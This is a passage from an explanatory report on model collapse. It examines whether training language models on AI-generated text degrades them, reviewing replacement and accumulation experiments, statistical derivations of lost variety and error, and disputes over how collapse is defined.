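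The argument is stronger for private data, which no public archive contains. It is also stronger for recent text, though for a different reason. Fagan (2026) argues in *Training Data Governance* that sites have lost traffic to AI search summaries and have responded with paywalls, restrictions and lawsuits. Those barriers favour developers who collected the text earlier or can afford licences, and would do so even if AI text did no damage to models.

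### Testing the comparison

Radioactive contamination only adds background to a radiation detector's readings. A language model isn't a measuring instrument, and it can learn from AI text that is accurate and informative. Whether AI text harms a model depends on the text's quality and its share of the corpus, which researchers can test by training models on different mixtures. Anyone who compares AI text to contaminated steel is assuming harm that these experiments would have to demonstrate.

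Air carried fallout around the world, so a steelworks could not avoid it by moving. A developer can avoid much AI text by choosing sources, since it is far rarer on government and university sites than on commercial ones. Unlike fallout, though, AI text can also spread through datasets that developers share. IBM's *Why every AI writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper* (2026) reports that Cornell University researchers found the name Elias in 26.5% of 20,000 stories from four current models. The researchers suspect that the habit came from WildChat, a widely reused set of a million conversations with GPT-3.5, although only 166 of those conversations featured an Elias. On their account, models trained on WildChat picked up the pattern, and developers then used those models to make newer datasets. This is still a hypothesis, and training models to avoid copyrighted characters may have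 reinforced the habit. If the hypothesis is right, a very small amount of AI text can have a large effect on style, but an overused name is not evidence that the models have become less capable.

An instrument can measure the radioactivity of steel, but steelmakers have no cheap way to remove the cobalt-60 because its atoms are spread through the metal. Web text poses a different problem, because a developer can easily delete a page but often can't tell whether a machine wrote it. OpenAI tells people who check its contractors' work that AI detectors are unreliable and forbids their use, according to documents described in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Errors matter less when a developer filters billions of pages, because an imperfect filter can still reduce the share of AI text.

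The comparison with steel makes the trend in contamination look better than it is. Fallout declined after governments stopped most nuclear tests, but AI text doesn't decay, and its share of web pages is still growing. Developers therefore can't realistically wait for the web to clear, although waiting worked for most users of steel. Chiodo suggests mandatory labels for AI content but expects them to be hard to enforce. Data only a few years old may still be lightly contaminated. Burden and colleagues think text from 2024 might be clean enough for training, and the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues measured imply that about 11% of pages contained AI text at the start of 2025.

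Only a few specialised instruments required old steel, while every developer of a large model wants trillions of tokens of clean text. However, a piece of salvaged steel can go into only one instrument, but any number of developers can copy the same archive. Some uses, such as measuring how often an AI detector mistakes human writing for AI output, do depend on old text as Geiger counters depended on old steel.

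People can also keep producing clean text by writing more, as the newsletter Glacial Errata points out. Developers already pay for this on a large scale. Some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, and the company's suppliers remove those who use AI for the work. But if a writer produced 1,000 words an hour for $50, close to the pay reported for some of these projects, replacing the 1.4 trillion tokens that Chinchilla trained on would cost about $50 billion. Paid human writing is therefore practical for post-training, which needs far less text, but not as a substitute for the web in pretraining.

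## Models trained only on earlier models' output

The best-known experiments on whether AI text harms the next model test the most extreme case. Researchers train a model on human text, have it generate a new dataset, and train a second model on that dataset alone. The second model generates the data for a third, and so on. This loop is called replacement because each model's output replaces all earlier data, including the human text.

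Models trained only on earlier models' output get worse. They first lose whatever was rare in the human text. How fast they lose it depends on how much text each generation produces and how the software chooses words.

### How a rare word disappears

The simplest language model only counts words. If a word makes up 0.1% of the training text, the model gives it a probability p of 0.001, and it writes by drawing words at random with the probabilities it has counted. The chance that a sample of n words misses the word altogether is:

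(1 − p)^n

If a word has a probability of 0.001, it appears once on average in a sample of 1,000 words, but 37% of such samples don't contain it. A model trained on one of those samples gives the word a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it.

If the word survives, its frequency has usually changed by chance. It might appear three times, and the next model would then give it a probability of 0.003. Nothing in the loop corrects these changes, so the frequency drifts until it reaches zero or 100%. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares this with the Wright-Fisher model in genetics, in which a population of fixed size loses gene variants by chance until only one remains. The word-counting model eventually produces only one word, and each word's chance of being that word equals its share of the original text.

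That can take a very long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly words disappear when every generation produces as much text as the original corpus contained. If a word occurs c times in the original, the chance that it still occurs after k generations is about

1 − e^(−c × g_k)

where g_1 = 1 and each later value is g_k = 1 − e^(−g_(k−1)). The formula gives a lower bound that is close to exact for rare words.

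| Occurrences in the original corpus | Still present after 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 86% |

A word lasts for a number of generations roughly proportional to the number of times it appeared in the original corpus. If the corpus is ten times larger and the word is equally common in it, the word lasts about ten times as long. Suresh and colleagues checked their result on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, generating a million tokens each time. The formula also held closely for models that predict each word from the few words before it.

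Unlike models that only count words, large language models give at least a tiny probability to nearly every token. A word missing from one generation's data can therefore reappear in principle, although the model will write it less often than people do.

### Why variety shrinks even when the estimates are fair

The same loop reduces variety in continuous quantities, such as the brightness of an image. Suppose the original data follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with variance σ², which measures how widely the values spread around their mean. Each generation draws M values from the current curve and fits a new curve to them, which the next generation then draws from.

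Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. It estimates variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because the values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, this estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/M. The shortfall compounds:

expected variance after k generations = σ² × (1 − 1/M)^k

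With M = 100, each generation loses 1% on average, and about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations.

A standard correction, dividing by M − 1 instead of M, makes the estimate unbiased, so the expected variance stays at σ². Yet in almost every chain of models, the variance falls toward zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls reduce it. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. With M = 100, the factor typically differs from 1 by about 14%. After 100 generations, the median chain has about 36% of σ², while a few chains with very large variances keep the average at σ². After 1,000 generations, the median is below 0.01% of σ².

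The mean of the curve also drifts. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes this drift as a random walk with step size proportional to 1/√M. With unbiased fitting, the expected squared distance from the original mean after k generations is kσ²/M. For M = 100, the root-mean-square drift after 100 generations is therefore one original standard deviation.

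Shumailov, Gal and colleagues proved a version of this result for data with many dimensions. With samples of fixed size, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit while the variance shrinks to zero. But Suresh and colleagues showed that in one dimension the mean of each chain settles at some value, because it moves in smaller steps as the variance shrinks. They also found that the spread falls to almost nothing over roughly as many generations as there are values in each sample. If sampling is the only source of error, a chain that uses a million values per generation takes about a million generations to collapse.

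### Other sources of error

Sampling isn't the only source of error in a real model. Shumailov and colleagues name three:

- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples, as in the examples above. It disappears as samples become infinitely large.
- Functional expressivity error comes from a model family that cannot represent the data. A single bell curve cannot reproduce data with two separate peaks, however many values it is fitted to. If this were the only error, it would do all its damage in the first generation.
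- Functional approximation error comes from imperfect training. The procedure that adjusts the parameters, or the objective it pursues, can favour some solutions over better ones even with unlimited data.

These errors can add up or partly cancel out. A more flexible model can represent the data better, but it can also reproduce the random noise in a sample more closely.

Shumailov and colleagues divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, such as rare words, facts and styles. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that hardly resembles the original and usually has much less variety. A model in early collapse may still score well on average, because rare cases contribute little to the average. Researchers disagree about when collapse happens partly because they define it differently.

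### The OPT-125m experiment

The main language experiment by Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth the size of Chinchilla. They fine-tuned it, giving the already pretrained model a further, shorter round of training on WikiText-2, because training from scratch would have used too much energy.

The researchers then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with another 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset the same size as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and produced another, for nine generations in all. The researchers ran the sequence five times with different random seeds. They used the model that did best on human validation text as the base for later generations, and they say this may understate the collapse.

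They measured the damage by perplexity on human-written test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the human text.

In the first condition, each model trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and later generations trained on none of the original text. These later models lost 20 to 28 points, which put them at roughly 55 to 60. They predicted Wikipedia text much worse than the first model did, but still far better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

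In the second condition, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. The degradation was minor, and perplexity stayed at or below about 42 in the published graph. This suggests that a small amount of human text prevents most of the damage. However, these models trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the human text may not account for the whole difference.

The generated text lost variety and also accumulated errors. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with confused sentences about church architecture, the fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers scored the outputs with the original model and found that later generations wrote more text to which it assigned high probability. Later generations also wrote some text that the original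 model would almost never have produced, which means they had added errors of their own.

The researchers penalised repetition during generation to test whether repeated phrases caused the collapse. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, so repetition alone does not explain the collapse.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the loss. Beam search tracks the five most probable continuations and outputs the best one. The calculations above assume random draws, which reproduce a rare word at the right rate on average. But beam search leaves out most rare wording starting with the first generation, and a larger sample doesn't fix that.

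Shumailov and colleagues also found collapse in two simpler kinds of model trained from scratch: variational autoencoders, which they trained to generate images of handwritten digits, and Gaussian mixtures, which describe data with several bell curves. They note that the speed of collapse depends strongly on the problem, and that complete collapse may not occur within a small number of generations.

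### Which kinds of variety go first

Perplexity is a poor measure of what a model has stopped writing. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety directly. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model, over six generations on news summaries, scientific abstracts and short stories. Every generation started from the same pretrained model. They trained the first on human text and each later one only on its predecessor's output.

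They measured variety in wording by the percentage of three-word sequences that were distinct, and variety in sentence structure and meaning by the average distance between pairs of sentences. Higher scores mean more variety. Each cell below gives the scores for human text, the first model and the sixth.

| Task | Wording | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
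| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Variety in meaning hardly changed, although Guo, Shang and colleagues observed that sentences fitted together less well. Wording became less varied in every task. In stories, most of that loss came with the first model, which had trained only on human text, so it reflects the difference between a small model and human writers rather than the effect of training on AI text. Between the first and sixth models, sentence structure lost variety fastest in stories, but wording lost more variety in the other two tasks. The researchers' conclusion that variety fell fastest in stories therefore holds only for sentence structure over that period.

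Adding a fresh batch of human stories to each generation's data slowed the decline only slightly, whereas the 10% of human text in the OPT-125m experiment prevented most of the damage to perplexity. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a model may keep its ability to predict human text while its own writing grows more uniform.

Larger models also lose rare forms first. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters, for ten generations of 50,000 passages. They restarted from the same pretrained model every time and repeated each condition with five random seeds. They based their predictions on iterated learning experiments, in which people learn an artificial language from the previous learner's output and tend to make it more regular.

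Among 50 types of English sentence construction, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety after ten generations of LLaMA-2, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Irregular verb forms became 42.7% less common. Regular forms replaced rare ones such as "wrung" within three generations, but "went" mostly survived all ten.

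The researchers scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Accuracy on a separate test of combining familiar words in new ways followed the same pattern, rising from 34% to 39% and then falling to 21%. This pattern would be hard to predict from the loss of rare forms alone. They argue that learning from a limited sample first makes language more orderly, but then removes distinctions people need to communicate. The score held up when another model selected the most useful passages for training, but not when the selection was random.

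The score also rose and fell sooner with smaller samples. With 5,000 passages per generation instead of 50,000, it peaked after one or two generations. This fits the mathematical result that smaller samples speed up collapse.

### Social bias and general knowledge

The tails also include minority cases. A model that loses them may rely more on stereotypes, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, over five generations. They used 27,752 professional biographies, about 2 million tokens.

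The model generated each new biography by continuing the first 30 tokens of a human-written one. The human-written biographies averaged 78 tokens, so a substantial part of the training text was still human-written. One version of the experiment continued training the previous generation's model, while the other restarted each generation from the original model, as in the two language-variety experiments.

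The researchers measured how differently the model recognised the professions of men and women, with a higher score meaning a larger gap. They also tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Gender gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human biographies | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Continued training, generation 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% |
| Continued training, generation 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
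| Restarted each time, generation 1 | 17.5 | 42.2% |
| Restarted each time, generation 5 | 17.9 | 39.1% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general performance clearly declines. The first generation supports this, because the gap widened while MMLU scores hardly moved. The later results are less clear, because with continued training much of the increase in bias came after MMLU had fallen by several points. When the model wrote biographies from three human examples instead of continuing a human opening, the gap under continued training rose for two generations and then returned almost to its starting level. Fine-tuning on human biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, so AI text isn't the only possible cause.

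The MMLU scores are more relevant to a ceiling on capability. Under continued training, the model's score fell 10 points in five generations, and it fell to the level of guessing when the model wrote from examples. Restarting from the original model limited the loss to 3 points in the main version. Much of the damage under continued training therefore came from repeatedly retraining the same model on a narrow set of biographies, rather than from any one generation's biographies.

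Perplexity, however, made the models appear to improve. It fell from 16.07 to 10.55 under continued training because the researchers measured it on each generation's own training data, and the models' output had become easier to predict. Lower perplexity therefore doesn't prove that a model is improving unless people wrote the test text.

### When the software causes the collapse

The experiments described so far seem to show much faster damage than the calculations for large samples predict. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced some fast collapses to a setting in the software that generates the text. They tested eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly for three generations and in a few cases for five to eight.

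A computer produces random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, setting one seed for a batch of prompts gives every prompt the same random numbers. This makes certain tokens more likely to be chosen at certain positions, so the same phrases appear in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on those texts then makes the phrases more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same random numbers raise their chances again.

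With StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, repeating the seed reduced the share of four-word sequences that were unique from 98% to 15% in three generations. The share ended at 95% when Liu and Han changed the seed in each generation, and it stayed above 99% when they gave every prompt its own seed. In seven of the eight models, the repeated seed brought the share down to between 4.5% and 38%.

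Replacement still degraded the models when every prompt had its own seed. Five of the eight drifted slowly, as the mathematics predicts, and their output became between 33% and about 100% harder for a separate model to predict. The other three became incoherent within three generations, writing strings of symbols, word lists or text that switched between languages. Their diversity scores stayed high because the nonsense differed from one output to the next.

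Liu and Han found the same seed setting in the published code of an earlier collapse study by Kazdan and colleagues, which used a 27-billion-parameter model. Three quarters of the texts released for one generation were copies that appeared 54 to 60 times each. The setting can't explain the OPT-125m results, because those used beam search, which makes no random draws. Liu and Han ran most of their conditions only once, and they didn't establish how many other published collapses involve a repeated seed. Still, anyone citing a collapse within a few generations needs to know how the researchers generated the text.

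### What replacement can tell us about web text

Training models only on earlier models' output is a good way to study how damage builds up, because no new human writing hides it. The experiments show that a model's output is not a full substitute for the text it learned from. They also suggest looking for early damage in rare words, unusual constructions and minority cases rather than in average scores. They cannot show how much AI text harms a corpus when it appears on a quarter of the pages.

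The language experiments also used far less data, at most hundreds of thousands of short texts per generation, while developers train on trillions of tokens. At that scale, sampling error alone would take a very long time to remove anything that appears hundreds of times. Facts that appear only once or twice would still be at risk, and more text does not remove errors caused by imperfect training or by limits on what a model can represent.

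Nine or ten generations would take years outside a laboratory, because developers have to train and release each model, people have to publish its output, and crawlers have to collect that output before the next model can learn from it. At one generation a year, ten would take a decade, and ChatGPT has been available for less than four years.

AI text on the web comes from many different models, and much of it includes facts or edits from the people who publish it. Those people also leave out some of the worst output, which stays in the training data when models train only on earlier models' text.

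The least realistic assumption is that each generation discards all human text. No developer is known to train successive general-purpose models this way, and none has a reason to, because old web archives and books remain available. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but keeping real data and adding to it in each generation can reduce the damage.

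## Models trained on a mixture of human and machine text

Developers keep human text in the data when they train a new model. In most experiments and calculations on such mixed data, the model's error rises for a few generations and then levels off, whereas it can keep growing when only machine text remains. But once the error levels off, the models have also stopped improving, so mixed data could still limit AI capability even if it prevents collapse.

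### The loops that researchers compare

Researchers have studied four main ways of mixing human and machine data over many generations:

- With a fixed human set, every model trains on the same original human data plus output from earlier models.
- With fresh human data, each generation gets a new batch of human data as well as model output.
- With accumulation, each model's output joins everything collected so far, and the next model trains on all of it.
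- With accumulation under a fixed budget, nothing is thrown away, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size.

Alemohammad and colleagues ran such loops with image generators for their 2023 paper *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. In one, they kept the original photographs of faces and added the models' output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues report in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that the generator's error, measured as a statistical distance between generated and real images, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a loop needs enough fresh human data in every generation to maintain the quality and variety of its output.

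Bertrand and colleagues proved that a loop stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and the human share is high enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* gives the mixture as

D_t = (1 − λ) × D_0 + λ × p_t

where D_0 is the human data, p_t is the output of model t, and λ is the machine share, which can also change from round to round. A simple example shows why there can be a minimum human share. Suppose each model magnifies the error in its training data by a factor L. The next model then inherits λ × L times the last model's error, which shrinks only if λ × L is below 1. If L is 1.25, the machine share has to stay below 80%.

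In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that new data is usually added to old data rather than replacing it. They pretrained sequences of small language models and found that performance steadily worsened when new data replaced the old, but that accumulating data avoided the collapse. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan and colleagues then tested accumulation under a fixed budget. They found a gradual decline, worse than with full accumulation but much milder than with replacement. Their language results may overstate the damage, because code from this group contained the repeated seed that Liu and Han identified.

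### Why accumulation keeps random errors in check

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model estimates the weights from a batch of human examples. Because the outcomes contain random noise, its estimates are slightly off, with an expected squared error v. Each model then generates the outcomes for a new batch, again with random noise. The algebra is shorter if every batch has the same size and the same inputs, as assumed here.

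Under replacement, the second model inherits the first model's error and adds an independent error of the same typical size. The variances of independent errors add, so the expected squared error after k generations is k × v, where v is the expected squared error after one generation.

Under accumulation, the kth model trains on k batches at once, and its estimate is the average of what each batch alone would give. Write e_k for the kth model's error and z_k for the error that the noise in batch k would cause by itself. Batch k carries the error of the model that labelled it plus its own noise, e_(k−1) + z_k. Averaging over all batches gives

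k × e_k = (e_0 + e_1 + … + e_(k−1)) + (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_k)

where e_0 is zero because the first batch is human. Subtracting the same equation for k − 1 leaves

e_k = e_(k−1) + z_k / k

The newest batch is only one kth of the data, so its noise shifts the estimate by only one kth as much as it would alone. Squaring that shift gives 1/k², and the expected squared error is

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

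This sum of 1/i² terms stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. The human share of the data falls to 10% after ten generations and 1% after a hundred, but the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's.

*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, strengthened results of this kind for regression and bell curves. Earlier proofs described the average over many chains of models, while Ott's cover almost every individual chain. He found that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or old data is kept.

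The table gives results from the same calculation for the other loops. It shows the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's, assuming that machine data contains only random noise.

| Loop | After 10 generations | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| Accumulation, fixed budget | 2.65 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
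| Fixed human set plus as much new model output | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Fresh human data plus as much new model output | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accumulation, half of each later batch human | 0.33 | 0.06 | Falls towards 0 |
| Accumulation of human data only | 0.10 | 0.01 | Falls towards 0 |

A fixed budget adds error because each model sees only a sample of the pool and later models learn from the resulting mistakes, but the error still has a limit.

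Accumulating machine data keeps the error bounded but doesn't improve the model. After ten batches, the accumulation loop has an error of 1.55, while ten human batches would have reduced it to 0.10. New human data lowers the error, which falls to 0.33 by the tenth generation if half of every later batch is human. If the developer could also delete all the machine examples from that pool, the error would fall to 0.18, even though the pool would be little more than half as large. In this example, adding unchecked machine data is worse than adding nothing.

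### Errors that point the same way

Averaging reduces random noise because errors in different directions partly cancel. Language models also make systematic errors, such as favouring common wording, and these don't cancel. Suppose every model's output is shifted by the same amount, b, from what the model learned. After k generations, the shift adds up to (k − 1) × b under replacement and b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) under accumulation. The total under accumulation is 1.9b after ten generations and 4.2b after a hundred. Unlike the sum of 1/i², this sum grows without limit, though very slowly.

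If a share h of the training data in every round is new human text, the accumulated shift settles at b × (1 − h)/h. That equals b when half of the data is human and 9b when a tenth is. Adding more data with the same mixture doesn't reduce the shift.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives a related example in which each model has a systematic error that shrinks as its training sample grows. Under replacement, the chain stays accurate if sample sizes grow faster than the square of the generation number. It fails if they grow more slowly than that, even at rates that would control purely random errors.

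Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues drew the most pessimistic conclusion from systematic error in *Strong Model Collapse*, a 2024 paper. They found that if machine data makes up a constant share of the training set, even 1%, error eventually stops falling as the set grows. In the simplest version of the argument, a model is trained once on data in which a share q of the examples contains the shift b. The fitted model is then off by about q × b. More data shrinks the random part of the error towards zero, but the squared error never falls below q² × b².

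The result depends on four assumptions:

- The task is a form of regression, which is much simpler than pretraining a language model.
- The machine share stays constant as the dataset grows.
- The machine examples are wrong in a consistent way, and their error doesn't shrink with more data.
- Training gives human and machine examples equal weight, or at least never reduces the machine examples' weight to zero.

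*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites this work for the claim that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. The 1% result means that improvement eventually stops, not that a model trained on 1% machine data is bad. In the simple version, a 1% share produces an error floor that is one ten-thousandth of the squared error of a model trained only on machine data. A 25% share produces a floor that is one sixteenth of that error.

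Even a low floor could matter for a very large model. With the corrected scaling-law constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, going from 14 to 140 trillion clean tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.02. If machine text added a fixed 0.02 to the loss, it would cancel that gain. Adding only human text would lower the floor, because the machine share would fall.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025) challenged the assumption about persistent error in *When Models Don't Collapse*, a mathematical study of maximum-likelihood fitting with accumulating data. They proved that under standard conditions a chain of models can avoid collapse even as the human share of the data approaches zero. These conditions resemble the ones statisticians have long used to show that estimates approach the truth as data grows, so each model's error becomes small when its sample is large. They also showed that accumulating data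 does not guarantee protection from collapse, by constructing cases that break the conditions and in which models collapse arbitrarily quickly even though the original human data is still in the training set.

These results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing as machine data accumulates, and Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as a mixed dataset grows. If a model's error levels off, the answer to both questions is no. Which theory describes language models better depends largely on how big the systematic errors in AI text are and whether newer models reduce them.

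### One real observation per round

In May 2026, King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* that a single data point from the outside world could prevent collapse "in all cases". The study appeared in *Physical Review Letters*, but its preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), supports a narrower claim.

Jangjoo and colleagues studied exponential families, a class of simple statistical models. In each round, they fitted a model to M examples from the previous model plus m examples from outside. With no outside data and ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, the model drifts at random until it has lost most or all of its variety, much as the word-counting model ends up with a single word.

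One outside example in every round can prevent this, even if M is very large. The example shifts each fit only slightly, but always towards the real data, while the random errors have no preferred direction. Over many rounds, the small shifts add up enough to bring the model back.

The researchers count a chain as free of collapse if its parameters settle into a stable range of values, but the model can still be inaccurate. Their Poisson example models counts such as phone calls per hour. If the true mean is 10 and one real count is added each round, their formula implies that the model's estimate varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, the same as from averaging just two real counts. Averaging 10,000 real counts would give a standard deviation of 0.03.

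The preprint also says that the benefit of outside data depends on the details of the model and the data. The press release presents prior knowledge as another way to prevent collapse, but in the Poisson example the estimate still fell to zero with a prior alone. King's College London says the researchers saw similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network. They haven't yet tested large language models, which have far more parameters relative to their data than the theory assumes. The study is good evidence that a little human data can stop a loop from degenerating completely, but a developer who wants an accurate model needs much more human data.

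### Mixing experiments with language models

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, directly varied the share of machine-generated text in the training data. They used Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. They fine-tuned each model on human examples of a task, had it generate more examples, and fine-tuned it again on a mixture of the two. They didn't filter the generated examples, so wrong answers stayed in. The table shows the scores of the 6.9-billion-parameter model after one round.

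| Task | 0% machine data | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 58.3 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| School mathematics | 24.1 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Factual questions | 36.7 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 60.3 |
| Writing code | 18.9 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 10.4 |

The declines became statistically significant when machine text reached 30% of the mixture. Du and colleagues call shares up to 20% safe, saying that performance stayed within 3% of its starting level, but at 20% the mathematics score had fallen by 5% of its starting value and the code score by 7%. These two scores fell most, probably because a single wrong step makes the answer wrong.

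At 30% machine data, the smallest model lost 38% of its mathematics accuracy and the largest 16%. The losses were closer in percentage points, at 3.1 and 4.5, because the smallest model started with low accuracy. However, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models or datasets made collapse worse.

The study has serious flaws. It reports mathematics accuracy after one round with a 30% machine share as 19.3% in one table and 23.8% in another. Its claim that a model becomes overconfident before it becomes less accurate relies on the higher figure. Its formula for the safe machine share gives about 16% for the largest model, but the text gives 27%. A larger machine share also meant fewer human examples, so some of the decline may come from the loss of human data. The direction of the results is plausible, but the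 20% threshold isn't reliable, especially as a limit for pretraining on web text.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained two models, each with about a billion parameters, in six stages. At every stage after the first, the latest model regenerated the entire previous dataset, and the researchers added a new batch of human text. The human share of the data fell from 100% to about a sixth. This is harsher than accumulation because the original human text survives only in a version that models have repeatedly regenerated.

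With ordinary training on Wikipedia text, the LLaMA model's score fell from 75.1% to 63.3% on a grammar test and from 58.5% to 45.7% on a common-sense test. A steady supply of new human text didn't prevent these losses when the models kept rewriting all the older text. The models made ten passes through the data at each stage, so repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset may explain part of the decline.

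The researchers also proposed a remedy called truncated cross-entropy. A model is usually more confident about text it generated than about text it hasn't seen, so during training the method ignores every token the model already gives a probability above 0.9. More of the training signal then comes from unexpected tokens. The threshold matters because, in a simulation with a bell curve, ignoring too much made the variety grow without limit instead of shrinking.

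Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports that *npj Artificial Intelligence* published a study of this method, and that models could tolerate 2.3 times as high a proportion of synthetic data. In the preprint, however, the 2.3 figure refers to the number of rounds of regeneration before a model's accuracy on questions about the first batch fell below 75%. Its conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

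The method did less well on other tests. With it, LLaMA's common-sense score fell 13.4 points, from 61.8% to 48.4%, compared with a fall of 12.8 points under ordinary training. The final score was still higher than under ordinary training, mainly because the starting score was higher. The method may help models remember facts, but these scores don't show that it protects general ability from machine text.

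### What counts as collapse

Many of these disagreements are about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, sometimes several in the same paper. The table applies these definitions to a model whose average error on human data rises and then levels off, as it does under accumulation.

| Definition of collapse | Does an error that levels off count? |
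|---|---|
| A large, rapid rise in average error | Depends on what counts as large |
| Any rise in average error compared with human data alone | Yes |
| Average error that grows without limit | No |
| Variety that shrinks towards zero | Average error can't settle it |
| A changed scaling law, so that more data helps less than expected | Yes, if human data would have kept lowering the error |
| Distinct kinds of data that vanish or blur together | Average error can't settle it |
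| Loss of rare cases | Average error can't settle it |
| Output unlike anything in the human data | Average error can't settle it |

Alemohammad and colleagues, for example, regarded the doubled error in their image experiment as collapse because the model had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse in the same graph because the error had stopped growing. Whether the OPT-125m experiment shows collapse also depends on the definition. In its 2023 draft, perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which doesn't meet the definition based on unlimited growth, but the errors that later generations added do meet the last definition in the table.

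Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions rely on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all earlier data, but they still take the loss of rare cases seriously. Schaeffer and his co-author Sanmi Koyejo also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they are defending a position in the dispute as well as surveying it. However, their main point about definitions is easy to check against the papers and doesn't depend on their conclusion.

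The changed scaling law is the definition most relevant to a ceiling on capability. Unlimited growth in error would be a disaster, but developers would notice it and could go back to an older dataset. A scaling law that flattens early would be harder to notice, because each new model might be as good as the last or slightly better, yet worse than one trained on the same amount of human text.

### The loop closest to the real web

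The web most resembles the setup in which data accumulates and every round adds new human text. Archives keep old pages, so new AI text doesn't replace the human text developers already have. People also still write about half of new English articles, by Graphite's count.

The fixed-budget loop resembles real training in one respect, since no developer trains on everything ever published. But budgets have grown. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. A fixed budget would describe training better if developers stopped expanding their corpora or sampled only the current web.

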